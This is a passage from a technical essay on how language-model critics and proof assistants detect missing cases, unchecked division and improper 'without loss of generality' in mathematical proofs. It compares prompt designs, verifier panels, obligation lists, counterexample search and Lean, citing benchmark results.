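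The search produced 12 prompts. Proof Repair is the most relevant here because it turns the critic's habit of supplying missing arguments into a test. It tells the critic to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it can name concrete changes the proof needs. It also lists signs of an incorrect proof, including a missing case. With this prompt, GPT-OSS-120B identified the incomplete case analysis that it had previously filled in itself.

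The method depends on whether the critic thinks of the missing piece, so it should work better on n = 3k + 2 than on base −1. It may also reject proofs for harmless gaps. Naik and colleagues describe Proof Repair as rejecting a proof that needs non-trivial fixes, but the printed prompt makes no exception for trivial ones. A critic that expanded a valid "similarly" into a full calculation could count that as a repair.

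Taken together, the prompts from this search and a later one mention something close to each of the five kinds of omission:

| Kind | What the critic must look for | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete cases | missing cases, as a ground for rejection | Competition Coordinator |
| Boundary and degenerate values | edge cases and boundary conditions that the proof doesn't handle | Extreme Skeptic |
| Unchecked division | algebraic manipulation without a check that it is valid | Justification Gap Finder |
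| Improper "without loss of generality" | uses of the phrase that omit essential cases | Logic Chain Verifier |
| Overlooked solutions | for "find all" problems, whether the proof shows that no others exist | a topic-specific prompt from the later search |

None of the first 12 prompts asks specifically about overlooked solutions, and no prompt from either search covers all five kinds.

In their account of the experiment, Naik and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B found all but 3 of the 140 errors with the 12 prompts together. Their introduction gives "all but 5" for what seems to be the same result and doesn't explain the difference. The figure of 3 is better to use because it comes with the details of the test. The strictest single prompt, Extreme Skeptic, tells the critic to assume that the proof is incorrect until convinced otherwise. With that prompt, the model found 108 of the 140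 errors, or 77%. Verdicts also varied considerably between prompts, and those from Strict Grader and False Lemma Verifier differed on 51% of the problems.

The near-perfect total needs some discounting. The search kept revising the prompts until they worked on these same 140 proofs, and an error counted as found if any one of the 12 prompts found it. The same prompts did worse at pinpointing errors when other models used them:

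| Critic with the 12 prompts | Flawed proofs detected, of 140 | Share of detections that matched the described error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 137 | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 90 | 84.6% |

So GPT-OSS-20B gave the right reason for about 117 of the 140 proofs, and Qwen3.5-35B for about 76.

The prompts also produced false alarms, at rates of up to 37.3% for individual prompts on the full IMO-GradingBench. A critic that rejected a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts produced an objection would have a false-alarm rate at least that high, and probably much higher.

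### Telling the critic not to fill gaps

An earlier prompt, from Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), forbids the same habit. They had a model write a solution, improve it, then check it and revise it in response, as many times as necessary. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in every role, the procedure solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

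Their prompt for the checking stage tells the critic to act as a verifier and not as a solver, and neither to correct errors nor to fill gaps. The critic must go through the solution step by step and put every issue into one of two classes:

- A **critical error** breaks the logical chain, through either a fallacy or a factual mistake such as a wrong sum. The critic stops checking whatever depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases.
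- A **justification gap** is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete or not rigorous enough. The critic explains the gap, assumes that the conclusion is true and carries on.

Neither class is specifically for missing cases. The proof about n³ − n fits the second class, since its conclusion is true. The power equation is harder to classify. Its false final answer makes the flaw a critical error, but a critic can establish that only after finding x = 2 or x = 3. If it notices only that step 1 doesn't exclude other possibilities, it will record a justification gap, assume that the answer is right and move on. The instruction not to fill gaps would then discourage it from doing the calculation that exposes the error.

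The prompt also requires a quotation for every issue, to show where it occurs. For a missing case, the critic has to quote a neighboring line, most naturally the conclusion. It would be easy to add a rule that lets the critic write "missing after step 3" instead.

Huang and Yang accept a solution only if it passes the check five times in a row. They did not measure how well the critic works, but they report from experience that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes objects to gaps that mathematicians wouldn't consider gaps. An optional extra stage reviews the critic's objections and deletes the mistaken ones. In the paper they distinguish major from minor justification gaps, but the prompt doesn't ask the critic to.

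Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at the one problem that the procedure failed to solve has a missing case. The rest of the proof depends on the claim that every tile in an arrangement lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a single tile can be on the left in one row and on the right in another.

The same authors also address omissions in their prompt for writing solutions, which asks the model to state at the top whether its solution is complete or partial and accepts "fully resolving one or more cases" as an honest partial result. A solver that follows this instruction states which cases it couldn't treat, so the critic only has to find the cases the solver missed.

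Proof Repair and Huang and Yang's prompt give nearly opposite instructions, and nobody seems to have compared them on the same incomplete proofs. Proof Repair looks like the better choice for a missing case, because it at least asks the critic to work out what should have been there.

### Combining several verdicts

Because the 12 prompts raised too many false alarms to use directly, Naik and colleagues ran a second search for a combination that also accepts sound proofs. The resulting panel calls the critic 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialized prompts. It accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls judge it correct, so rejecting one takes five objections. The panel does not include Proof Repair, and its prompts are generally more tolerant of small gaps.

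On the full IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with this panel caught 86% of flawed proofs at a false-alarm rate of 14%. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort and no panel caught 95%. The 1,000 proofs include the 200 used in the search, which slightly inflates the panel's results. But the panel also helped on the other two datasets. On ProofBench, for instance, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs that got the same verdict in all three runs from 76.8% to 92.0%.

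When Naik and colleagues merged all the panel's prompts into one long prompt and ran it once, it did about as well as the ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt 12 times also did worse than the mixed panel. Their explanation is that calls with different tasks make less correlated mistakes. If that holds for omissions, the five questions in the checklist above should go to the critic in five separate calls. A single call for all five may give each question too little attention.

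The threshold of five objections could be a problem for missing cases. Nine of the 12 calls use a prompt that mentions missing cases. Suppose each of those nine has a 0.3 probability of noticing a particular one, independently of the others, and the remaining three calls accept the proof. The panel then rejects it with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{\,9-k}\approx 0.10,$$

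whereas at least one of the nine notices the case with probability 1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96. If each call has a 0.6 probability, the panel's figure rises to 0.73. An omission that is easy to see will get through the threshold, but a subtle one that two specialized prompts find will not.

Pessimistic verification rejects a solution if any check reports an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) tested three versions. The simple version has the critic read the whole proof several times. The vertical version splits the proof into short pieces and has the critic check each piece. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

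On IMO-GradingBench, a single reading by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of sound proofs and caught about 66% of flawed ones (the second figure follows from its balanced F1 of 76.8). The progressive version, with up to seven checks, accepted 85.0% of sound proofs and caught 81.6% of flawed ones. On a subset of 300 proofs, twelve full readings gave a slightly higher balanced F1 than the progressive version, 87 against 85, at about five times the cost. Majority voting over repeated readings hardly changed the results.

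Rejecting a proof on any objection, like the unanimous rule that Kong and colleagues used, produces more apparent false alarms, though some of these objections are correct. Huang and colleagues examined 20 IMO-GradingBench proofs that human graders had given full marks and GPT-5 had rejected. They judged that GPT-5 had found a critical error in 9 and a minor one in another 9, and that only 2 objections were baseless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, 18 of 20 were baseless. Rejecting on any objection therefore suits a strong critic much better than a weak one. Huang and colleagues were assessing their own method, but they published the cases.

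### Reading a proof in pieces

Splitting a proof into pieces makes the critic check each line more closely, but a missing case isn't in any of the pieces. Huang and colleagues' prompt for a piece makes this worse by leaving out one of the five items in their prompt for a whole solution, the check that the solution derives the conclusion the problem requires. The prompt for a piece includes the full solution as context but limits the check to the reasoning, theorems and assumptions in the given piece.

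Suppose we split the power equation after step 2. The first piece contains two true statements. The second contains a correct calculation and an answer that follows if the list in step 1 is complete, but step 1 is in the first piece. Both pieces could correctly pass their checks, and then a rule that rejects the solution if any check reports an error doesn't help.

In the progressive version with up to seven checks, only the first covers the whole proof. If a full reading finds a missing case with probability 0.3 and the checks of pieces never find it, the progressive version catches it 30% of the time. Twelve independent full readings would catch it 99% of the time. The balanced F1 scores of 85 and 87 don't show this difference, because they cover all errors, and missing cases may be a small share of those errors.

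The assumption that pieces never help is too pessimistic, as a case from the same paper shows. The problem asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers with

$$f(x-f(xy))=f(x)\,f(1-y)$$

for all x and y. The solution shows that, apart from a few simple functions, the smallest positive integer k with f(k) = 0 must be 2 or 3. For k = 2 it then writes that it is looking for a solution that is zero exactly at the even numbers, and finds one. It never shows that every function with k = 2 has that form, and it makes a similar assumption for k = 3. All five functions that it lists do satisfy the equation, and human graders gave the proof full marks. GPT-5, checking only a piece of the proof, objected that the solution had not established that there were no others.

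This omission is a case of overlooked solutions. The critic could find it in one piece of the solution because the author had written down the unproved assumption. If the solution had skipped k = 3, no piece would have included a line about it.

The question a critic is asked about each step also matters a lot. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* describes an agent that treats every step as unverified by default and traces what it relies on. On a set of 21 proofs, a critic that judged each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The step-level agent rejected all 10, but failed to verify 3 of the valid proofs. The comparison is only suggestive because it uses just 21 selected proofs, and it doesn't separate omissions from other errors. To see how the question could help with omissions, suppose a proof checks two of the three possible remainders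 mod 3 and concludes "so 3 divides n³ − n for every integer n". A critic asked what this line relies on should answer that it needs all three remainders, then find only two in the proof. A critic asked only whether the line is true could miss the gap, because the line is true.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that writes long proofs in sections and has a reviewer check each one for problems such as counterexamples, boundary cases and assumptions stronger than the problem allows. After the sections are assembled, several more reviewers read the original problem and the whole document as one argument. Lin and colleagues list an omitted case among the reasons that sections can each look plausible but fail together as a proof. They do not report how many omissions the final reading catches. For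 anyone who checks proofs in pieces, the simplest precaution is probably to ask a critic that has the whole proof about missing cases and overlooked solutions, and to leave questions about division and theorem conditions to the critics that read the pieces.

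## Listing what a solution must cover, then checking each item

A critic can first list what a complete answer to the particular problem must establish, then look for the passage that settles each item. This list is more specific than a generic checklist, which has the same questions for every solution. The method helped on clinical notes, where the critic could copy its list from a transcript, but a critic of mathematics has to derive the list.

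### The procedure on the power equation

1. Read only the problem. Write down every case, condition and exclusion that any complete solution must settle, each as a statement that someone could check.
2. Read the solution. For each obligation, quote the passage that settles it.
3. Mark the obligation "met" if a passage settles it, "unmet" if no passage does, and "open" if that isn't clear yet, for example because the passage relies on a theorem whose conditions need checking.
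4. Work on the open items until each is met or unmet. Try to supply each unmet item, to see whether its absence matters.

Two separate calls to the critic enforce the order. The first call contains only the problem, and the second contains the solution and the finished list.

For the power equation, a power of a nonzero base can equal 1 only if the exponent is 0 or the base is 1 or −1. This gives three obligations to check against the four-step solution:

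| Obligation | Passage that settles it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Find every x where the exponent is 0 and the base is not | step 3 finds x = 4 and x = 5 | met |
| Find every x where the base is 1 | step 2 finds x = 1 and x = 4 | met |
| Find every x where the base is −1 and the exponent is even | none | unmet |

The critic initially marks the first row as open because the solution has no line showing that the base is nonzero at 4 and 5. The bases there are 1 and 5, which any reader can check at once, so the critic changes the mark to met and notes that it did the check itself. Supplying the third item changes the answer, so the critic rejects the solution.

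### One flaw rejects, but acceptance needs every obligation

The value x = 2 alone is enough to reject the four-step solution, because a solution must meet every obligation in the table to be accepted. The share of obligations met is therefore a poor basis for a verdict, since a proof that meets 19 of 20 may still prove nothing. *VeriBench* (2026) makes the same argument about benchmarks for verified software, where one broken stage invalidates the whole result and averaging the stages would hide the failure.

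This asymmetry has a cost for sound solutions. Suppose a critic wrongly marks a met obligation as unmet 2% of the time, independently for each item, and rejects a solution if any item is unmet. Its false-alarm rate on a sound solution with m obligations is

$$1-0.98^{m},$$

which is 6% for 3 obligations, 33% for 20 and 64% for 50. A second look at each objection helps a lot. If it overturns three quarters of the baseless ones, the rate for 20 obligations falls from 33% to about 10%.

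The catch rate doesn't depend on the length of the list in the same way. To catch a single omission, the critic must have the missing item on its list and judge that item correctly.

OC-PVerify (Obligation-Covered Pessimistic Verification), the critic in *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage*, works this way. It extracts the highest-risk obligations, which can be the conditions of a theorem, a case split, a result from elsewhere, the link between an object and the property it should have, or the link from the argument to the conclusion. The first error it finds decides the verdict, but it checks each reported flaw against the proof before rejecting it. An optional audit then looks for fatal obligations that the check did not cover.

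The results on IMO-GradingBench are mixed. On 300 proofs, the older progressive method of Huang and colleagues, which checks the whole proof and then ever smaller pieces, still performed best, with 90.0% of its verdicts correct. On the first 50 proofs, OC-PVerify raised accuracy from 84.0% to 92.0% (from 42 correct verdicts to 46) and F1 from 0.826 to 0.920. Even if only those four verdicts changed, the p-value would be 0.125, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

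A separate audit of whether proofs deserved full credit reached 96.0% accuracy. It rejected some sound proofs but accepted no flawed ones. However, the critic had the grading rubric, which is close to a ready-made list of obligations, so the result is weak evidence that a critic can write a good list itself.

### Keeping a step open until something closes it

The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* splits a proof into single deductions and marks them all "open". It then writes out each deduction in full and sorts everything the deduction uses into three groups: statements from the proof itself, non-trivial results from outside it, and routine facts such as the rules of algebra.

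A step counts as verified only when the deduction is valid and every outside result has a proof or a precise source, along with a note on why it applies. A step counts as flawed only if the agent can identify a specific problem, such as a false statement or an inference that doesn't follow from the written premises. The agent then investigates its own objection and reopens the step if the problem is only one of wording or convention. It accepts the proof when every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five attempts in a row make no progress on the open steps.

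This last rule matters when an omission leaves a true claim unproved. In the proof about n³ − n, the conclusion has no counterexample. The agent could still reject the proof by calling the step from two remainders to "every integer" an invalid inference. If it doesn't, its instructions forbid closing the step by replacing the author's argument with a different one, so it has to leave the step open and reject the proof anyway.

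The rule about outside results has a more limited effect. Weber's mathematicians disagreed about the student argument "n² = 3x, so n · n = 3x, thus 3 divides n". The agent would record that the last step uses the fact that 3 divides n whenever it divides n². That fact is standard and easy to source, so the agent would probably verify the step, but a human grader could still see from the record exactly what the student assumed.

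The rule is more useful when the outside result is false. One research proof relied on the claim that a version of the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, always doubles when one space covers another twice. The proof applied this to infinite spaces, where it can fail. An agent required to prove that exact claim or cite a source for it can't do so.

The test set had 21 proofs of research-level problems from a public challenge called FirstProof. A critic got credit for a flawed proof only if it also located an offending step. These are averages over three trials:

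| Critic | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| The step-level agent | 8 | 10 |

The agent caught one more flawed proof than the sentence-by-sentence critic and rejected one more valid proof, so both got 18 of 21 right. Most of the gain over reading the whole proof could therefore come from going slowly, and only a little from recording what each step uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a one-line prompt to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". It may have seen discussions of these problems during training, which would make its score meaningless, but the simpler explanation that the prompt was good is hard to rule out.

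The agent's three failures on valid proofs came from unstated conventions. In one, experts in the field take a certain group to be linear (representable by matrices), but the agent refused to assume it. The agent accepted that proof when it received the reference solution and the conditions of the problem. So an item can stay open because the critic lacks background that the intended reader has, and the remedy is to supply it.

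### Checking the structure before the lines

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe a system in which some agents write proofs for open research problems and others check them. Its authors had noticed that a verifier responsible for everything spread its attention too thinly and missed critical problems. They therefore divided the check into six phases, and the first five concern the structure of the proof:

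1. Compare the claim that the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word. Any change is a failure, such as a weaker conclusion or a narrower range of values.
2. Check that the proof addresses every part of the problem and contains an actual argument.
3. Look up every cited theorem, and check that the source states it in that form and that its conditions hold here.
4. Check the tree of subgoals that every proof must declare. Each subgoal needs a resolution, and each condition of a cited theorem must appear as a subgoal of its own.
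5. Apply any extra rules from human experts.

The line-by-line check, phase 6, starts only if the proof passes all of these.

Phase 4 would expose the error in the claim that ax² + 2x + 1 = 0 has two real solutions exactly when a < 1, because a solver who cites the discriminant rule has to write "a is not 0" as a subgoal and can't prove it. Phase 1 checks for proofs that cover a special case and present it as the whole theorem, a large omission that An and colleagues saw models make.

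The system solved five of the 18 research projects it was tested on, which came from seven experts or groups of experts. With GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex as the verifier, it judged 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. The experts later accepted all 17, so the verifier had caught every flawed candidate. But with only 17 acceptances, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could be as high as about 16% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The experts didn't review the 197 rejected candidates, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

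There is some evidence that models tend to leave steps out when solving these problems. An and colleagues gave two of the solved problems, both in probability, to GPT-5.5 Pro in five single attempts each, and all ten proofs lacked essential steps. Both problems needed matching lower and upper bounds. When QED did not require the prover to tag its hardest steps and write them out in full, the prover developed the easier lower bound but only sketched the upper bound. On a list of the two bounds, only the lower one would count as proved. The researchers didn't remove the structural phases one by one across all projects, because experts would have had to read too many more proofs, so we can't tell how much phases 2 and 4 contributed.

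### When the list itself lacks a case

A critic that forgets base −1 when it writes the list will find every row met and accept the four-step solution.

The best protection against a missing case is a row for everything the other rows don't cover. *ProofSketcher* (2026) describes a checker that creates such rows by a fixed rule. Whenever a proof splits on a condition, the checker adds one obligation for the case where the condition holds and another for the case where it doesn't. If the proof about n³ − n splits on "n = 3k" and then on "n = 3k + 1", the rule leaves a third obligation for all other integers, which covers n = 3k + 2 even if nobody thought to list it.

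For the power equation, the remaining row would be "the exponent is not 0 and the base is not 1". A critic that seriously tries to rule out this row will find (−1)² = 1, but it could also write "no other cases" and miss the counterexample. The rule also works only if the critic recognizes that step 1 divides the problem into cases. If it reads the step as two separate facts about powers, it has no list of cases to complete.

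Making several lists also helps. If each of three lists omits base −1 half the time, and the omissions are independent, all three omit it one time in eight. Omissions by the same model won't be independent, so it makes sense to use different models, or to ask one model for a list and another for a number that no item on the list covers. OC-PVerify's final audit has the same purpose as this second request.

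### When the list comes from the solution

A list taken from the solution tends to have the same gaps as the solution, though it is easier to make than one taken from the problem because the steps are already there. *Prover is the judge* (2026), a blog post about coding agents that write security software with machine-checked proofs, gives an example. An agent wrote an encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption method that comes in several sizes, and fixed the encoding at two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest size. Every proof obligation passed because the specifications matched the code, and the encoder failed silently for the larger sizes.

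Results on ordinary proofs fit this pattern. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, split each step of a proof into smaller moves and attach an obligation to each according to its type. For a case split, the obligation is that the cases are valid and cover everything, and for a discarded branch, that the branch is impossible. The system checks some of the obligations with the proof assistant Lean. Wang and colleagues compared it with a single direct judgment by the same model, GPT-5.4, on natural errors in proofs that GPT-4o wrote:

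| Problem set | Method | Flawed proofs caught | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | direct judgment | 189 of 197 | 33 of 153 |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 189 of 197 | 14 of 153 |
| University | direct judgment | 66 of 70 | 22 of 130 |
| University | FaithSieve | 64 of 70 | 9 of 130 |

The obligations cut the false-alarm rate by more than half, and the share of verdicts that also named the right first error rose from 72.3% to 81.4% on the olympiad set. But the catch rate didn't rise on either set. This would be expected if the list comes from the text, although the direct judgment already caught about 95% of the flawed proofs, which left little room for improvement.

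Splitting a solution can also change it. Two experts who checked 50 of the decompositions found that 43 preserved the first error. Wang and colleagues had instructed the model not to correct anything and to keep words such as "only" and "all". In the power equation, for example, changing "if" to "only if" in step 1 would move the first error from step 4 to step 1.

A critic can avoid inheriting a solution's gaps by making two lists. The first comes from the problem and contains what any answer must settle, such as the range of values in the claim and, for "find all" problems, proof that nothing else qualifies. The second comes from the solution and contains what its argument relies on, such as divisors being nonzero and the conditions of theorems being met. The first list is the one that can reveal a missing case, and the critic should finish it before starting the second.

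### When the solution takes another route

A list drawn from the problem has the opposite weakness, because it can reflect one way of solving it. Suppose a solver writes that a power of a nonzero base equals 1 only if the exponent is 0 or the absolute value of the base is 1, finds the candidates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and substitutes all of them. The solution is complete, but no line treats base −1 separately. A critic that looks for a passage headed "base −1" will mark that case as missing and reject a sound solution.

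Human graders face the same difficulty. According to a commenter in the discussion of *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a clean answer that matches the expected proof is quick and easy to grade, but coordinators have to work through a messy, non-standard one to determine whether it is valid.

The critic can reduce the problem by stating each obligation as a result and leaving the method open. For n³ − n, "proves the claim for n = 5, 8, 11 and so on" is better than "treats the case n = 3k + 2", because a solver who factors the expression into three consecutive integers meets the first but not the second. For the power equation, the critic can ask which line accounts for x = 2. Before rejecting a solution, the critic should also use the second look at each objection to check whether a more general argument covers the supposedly missing item.

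Some requirements apply only to one approach, such as the conditions of a theorem that other solvers never use. These belong on the list drawn from the solution.

### What the checks cost

Checking each obligation separately can take many tokens. In a test on 50 problems, a direct judgment by GPT-5.4 used about 900 tokens per problem and FaithSieve used about 125,000, or 137 times as many. Much of the difference comes from translating claims into Lean and searching for proofs, so a list that a critic checks in ordinary language should take far fewer. QED's five successful projects cost between roughly $50 and $1,000 each, including writing the proofs.

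Some of the extra computation may be worthwhile. On 200 short reasoning tasks, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, judge each problem directly 241 times, which used about as many tokens as FaithSieve. The majority vote named the right first error, or correctly found none, 51.0% of the time, compared with 61.0% for FaithSieve. On 90 of the tasks, all 241 votes were identical, so more votes would not have changed the result.

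To save work, checkers usually examine only the risky items. FaithSieve scores how suspicious each move is and sends only the suspicious ones, 1,720 of 5,458 (31.5%), to its careful checks. This can filter out an error before the careful checks begin. In a sample of 25 flawed proofs, the selected moves included the first error in 23. Missing cases might be caught less often, because an omission doesn't make any written move look suspicious, so it would be prudent to always check case splits and final conclusions.

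QED saves money by running the structural phases first, since a proof that answers the wrong question doesn't need a line-by-line check. A list drawn from the problem also saves money when someone grades many solutions to the same problem, as developers do when they use a critic in training. They write the list only once, so they can afford to have an expert correct it.

Stopping at the first unmet obligation saves even more checking, but it works better for reaching a verdict than for giving feedback. An author told about only one missing case may fix it and resubmit a proof that still lacks another.

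## Checking coverage by machine: counterexample search and proof assistants

A computer can do part of this checking. A short program can search for values that break a claim, and a proof assistant, which checks proofs written in a formal language, rejects a proof if any case lacks an argument. Both need a precise statement, which someone has to derive from the written solution, and an omission can go unnoticed during that step.

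### Trying small and boundary values

In the power equation, the exponent x² − 9x + 20 equals (x − 4)(x − 5), which is never negative when x is an integer. A program can therefore compute the power exactly for every integer from −10 to 10, and it finds that x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 all work. The four-step solution lists only three of these, and the search finds the other two without anyone having to think of base −1.

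A search through decimals is less reliable because rounding can make the program test a number slightly off 2. At that number, a negative base with a fractional exponent has no real value, so the program skips the solution, as plotting software does.

A counterexample search can also miss failures if it tries too few different values. The false cyclic inequality fails only when its three variables all differ. A program that tries all 27 triples made of 1, 2 and 3 finds failures at (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), but one that tries only 0 and 1 finds none. A search should use at least as many different values as there are variables. It should also include the exact special values, such as a = 0 for the equation ax² + 2x + 1 = 0.

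A search can also wrongly suggest that a solution is missing. In the IMO problem about sums of rounded-down multiples of α, the value α = 0.01 meets the condition for every n up to 99 and fails at n = 100. A program that stops at n = 50 would report 0.01 as a solution that the solver missed. Someone has to confirm that a reported solution is real before counting its absence against the solver.

Counterexample search doesn't help when the claim is true but the proof skips a case, as with n³ − n, because the program tests only the claim, not the proof.

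A counterexample search can find more missing cases if it tests the assumptions an argument relies on. A proof that treats only n = 3k and n = 3k + 1 and then concludes "for every integer n" assumes that every integer has one of those forms, and n = 2 is a counterexample. The inequality a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ a²b + b²c + c²a holds for all nonnegative numbers, so testing it cannot reveal a gap in its proof. But a proof that assumes a ≥ b ≥ c by symmetry relies on both sides staying the same when two variables swap. Testing that assumption refutes it, because the right side is 23 at (1, 2, 3) and 25 at (2, 1, 3).

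A counterexample search can expose some omissions in proofs of true claims, but only after a person or a critic has written down the unstated assumption. It can't do this for xʸ = yˣ, because the solver's assumption that (2, 4) is the only pair is true, and only a proof can establish that.

### How Lean keeps track of cases

Lean is a proof assistant widely used by mathematicians. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the user's commands produce a complete formal proof, which is checked by a small trusted component called the kernel. As the user works, Lean keeps a list of goals, each with a statement to prove and the assumptions available. The proof is finished only when no goals remain.

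To split a proof into cases, the user normally starts from an "or" statement that is already proved or assumed. The documentation of Rocq, a close relative of Lean formerly called Coq, describes how splitting "A or B" produces one goal for each alternative. Lean does the same. For n³ − n, the user would first prove

$$n \bmod 3 = 0\ \text{ or }\ n \bmod 3 = 1\ \text{ or }\ n \bmod 3 = 2,$$

and then get three goals. Without the third alternative, the statement is false and has no proof, so the user can't begin the split. The user could also split on a single condition, such as "n is a multiple of 3". Lean then creates a second goal for every other integer, and it stays on the list until the user has dealt with both remaining remainders.

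### "Without loss of generality" in a proof assistant

Lean users can make a symmetry assumption with a command called `wlog`. According to the documentation in Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained library of mathematics, the command adds the assumption to the main goal and creates a second goal, where the user must show that the case where the assumption fails reduces to the case where it holds. To show this, the user may take for granted that the claim is true whenever the assumption holds, including with the variables in a different order.

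Anyone trying to prove the false cyclic inequality would get stuck on that new goal. At (1, 2, 3), the assumption a ≥ b ≥ c fails, and the inequality becomes 23 ≥ 25, which is false. Reordering the numbers to (3, 2, 1) satisfies the assumption but changes the inequality to 25 ≥ 23, which is true.

With the true inequality, the author would get the same goal and could prove it. For example, reordering (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 1) gives 36 ≥ 25, and the claim at (1, 2, 3) is 36 ≥ 23. In general, the author has to show that the reordered bound is at least as strong as the one needed, which takes a line of algebra. A written proof can omit that line without anyone noticing, but in Lean the goal stays open until the author proves it.

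mathlib's *tactic.wlog*, which documents an older version of the command, lists the obligations more explicitly. One goal is to show that the chosen orderings cover all possible cases, and others are to show that the claim survives each reordering.

In *Without Loss of Generality*, Harrison (2009) asked what the title phrase should mean in a proof assistant. Working in HOL Light, he considered two readings. An author may mean that there are six very similar proofs, one for each ordering of three numbers, and that the reader can do the other five. Or the author may be appealing to a general principle by which the special case implies the whole claim. Harrison preferred the second, because an author who meant the first would probably have written that the other cases are similar.

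His main algebraic example is Schur's inequality, which states that for nonnegative a, b and c and any integer k ≥ 0,

$$a^k(a-b)(a-c)+b^k(b-a)(b-c)+c^k(c-a)(c-b)\ \ge\ 0.$$

To prove it, Harrison first established a general theorem about any property P of three real numbers. If P still holds after swapping the first two numbers or the last two, and P holds whenever x ≤ y ≤ z, then P holds for all real x, y and z. The proof begins by showing that the three numbers must be in one of the six possible orders.

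Applying this theorem to Schur's inequality leaves two goals, one for symmetry and one for the sorted case. HOL Light proved the symmetry goal automatically, using the fact that order doesn't matter in addition and multiplication. For the false cyclic inequality, the symmetry goal would be false. The inequality holds at (3, 2, 1), but swapping the first two numbers gives the false statement 23 ≥ 25.

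A symmetry that is obvious on paper can take a lot of work to prove. In geometry, authors often place a point at the origin without loss of generality, which is legitimate only if shifting everything leaves the claim unchanged. Harrison quotes Hales, who found that "formal proofs by symmetry are much harder than anticipated" and needed nearly a hundred lemmas for one project. Harrison's solution was to store a theorem for each geometric concept, such as an angle or a midpoint, describing how the concept behaves under a shift. His software applies these theorems automatically. If it can't complete the symmetry argument, perhaps because a concept has no stored theorem, it returns the unfinished goal to the user.

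An open goal in a proof assistant isn't automatically an error in the written proof, since nobody would want a student to write a hundred lemmas about shifting triangles. A reviewer still has to decide whether the intended reader could prove the goal immediately.

### Cancelling a factor and dividing by zero

Going from x · x = 3 · x to x = 3 means cancelling x, and Mathlib's cancellation theorems require a proof that the cancelled factor isn't zero. The user can't supply one here, because x = 0 satisfies the equation. Mathlib also has a theorem that a product is zero exactly when one of its factors is. Applied to x(x − 3) = 0, it gives "x = 0 or x − 3 = 0", so the user has two cases to treat.

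Lean doesn't require a proof that a fraction's denominator isn't zero, because it defines x/0 as 0. Its developers mention two alternatives, requiring that proof or returning a result marked as possibly missing. They say a default value is standard in proof assistants and more convenient, because users don't have to carry proof obligations or analyze cases at every step. Those obligations would help a reviewer who is looking for unchecked division.

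Some careless simplifications still fail in Lean. For example, x/x = 1 is false there when x = 0, since 0/0 is 0. But x²/x = x is true for every real x, including 0. Suppose a problem asks for all real x with x²/x = 0, and a solver simplifies the left side to x and answers x = 0. In ordinary mathematics the equation has no solution, because the left side is undefined at 0. In Lean, "x²/x = 0 exactly when x = 0" is a theorem, so a critic that relies on this theorem will accept the wrong answer.

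Lean users disagree somewhat about how much this matters. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2020), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard argued that no theorems apply to a/b when b is zero, so someone who divides by zero by accident won't be able to prove anything about the result. This describes the cancellation theorems well but is too strong as a general rule. Buzzard later gave an exception in a discussion of theorems that work because of default values (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023). The identity (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds in Lean without any condition on c.

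Subtraction has a similar trap. When a difference of natural numbers would be negative, Lean defines it as 0, so 0 − 1 is 0. Suppose a translator writes the power equation for natural numbers x. At x = 2, Lean computes 4 − 10 as 0 and adds 5, so the base is 5 instead of −1. It computes 4 − 18 as 0 and adds 20, so the exponent is 20 instead of 6. The power also becomes 5²⁰ at the other true solutions, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the translated equation has no solutions.

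### FaithSieve

FaithSieve is the system that cut the false-alarm rate on olympiad-level and university-level proofs without raising the catch rate. Wang and colleagues designed it to use Lean on single moves in a proof written in ordinary language. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits each numbered step into moves with one inference each and arranges them in a tree. Each node is a proof state, which holds the facts available at that point and the statement still to prove. A case split gives a node several branches. In the paper's example, a proof splits on whether m is odd or even, and each branch gets its own assumption and its own goal.
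2. From its scores for how suspicious each move looks, FaithSieve picks the earliest suspicious move and up to six moves before it.
3. For each of these, it writes the obligation that goes with the type of move, such as full coverage for a case split. For a change of goal, the obligation is that proving the new goal is enough to prove the old one.
4. It translates the obligation into Lean and scores how faithful the translation is. If the score is too low, the model revises the translation and tries again.
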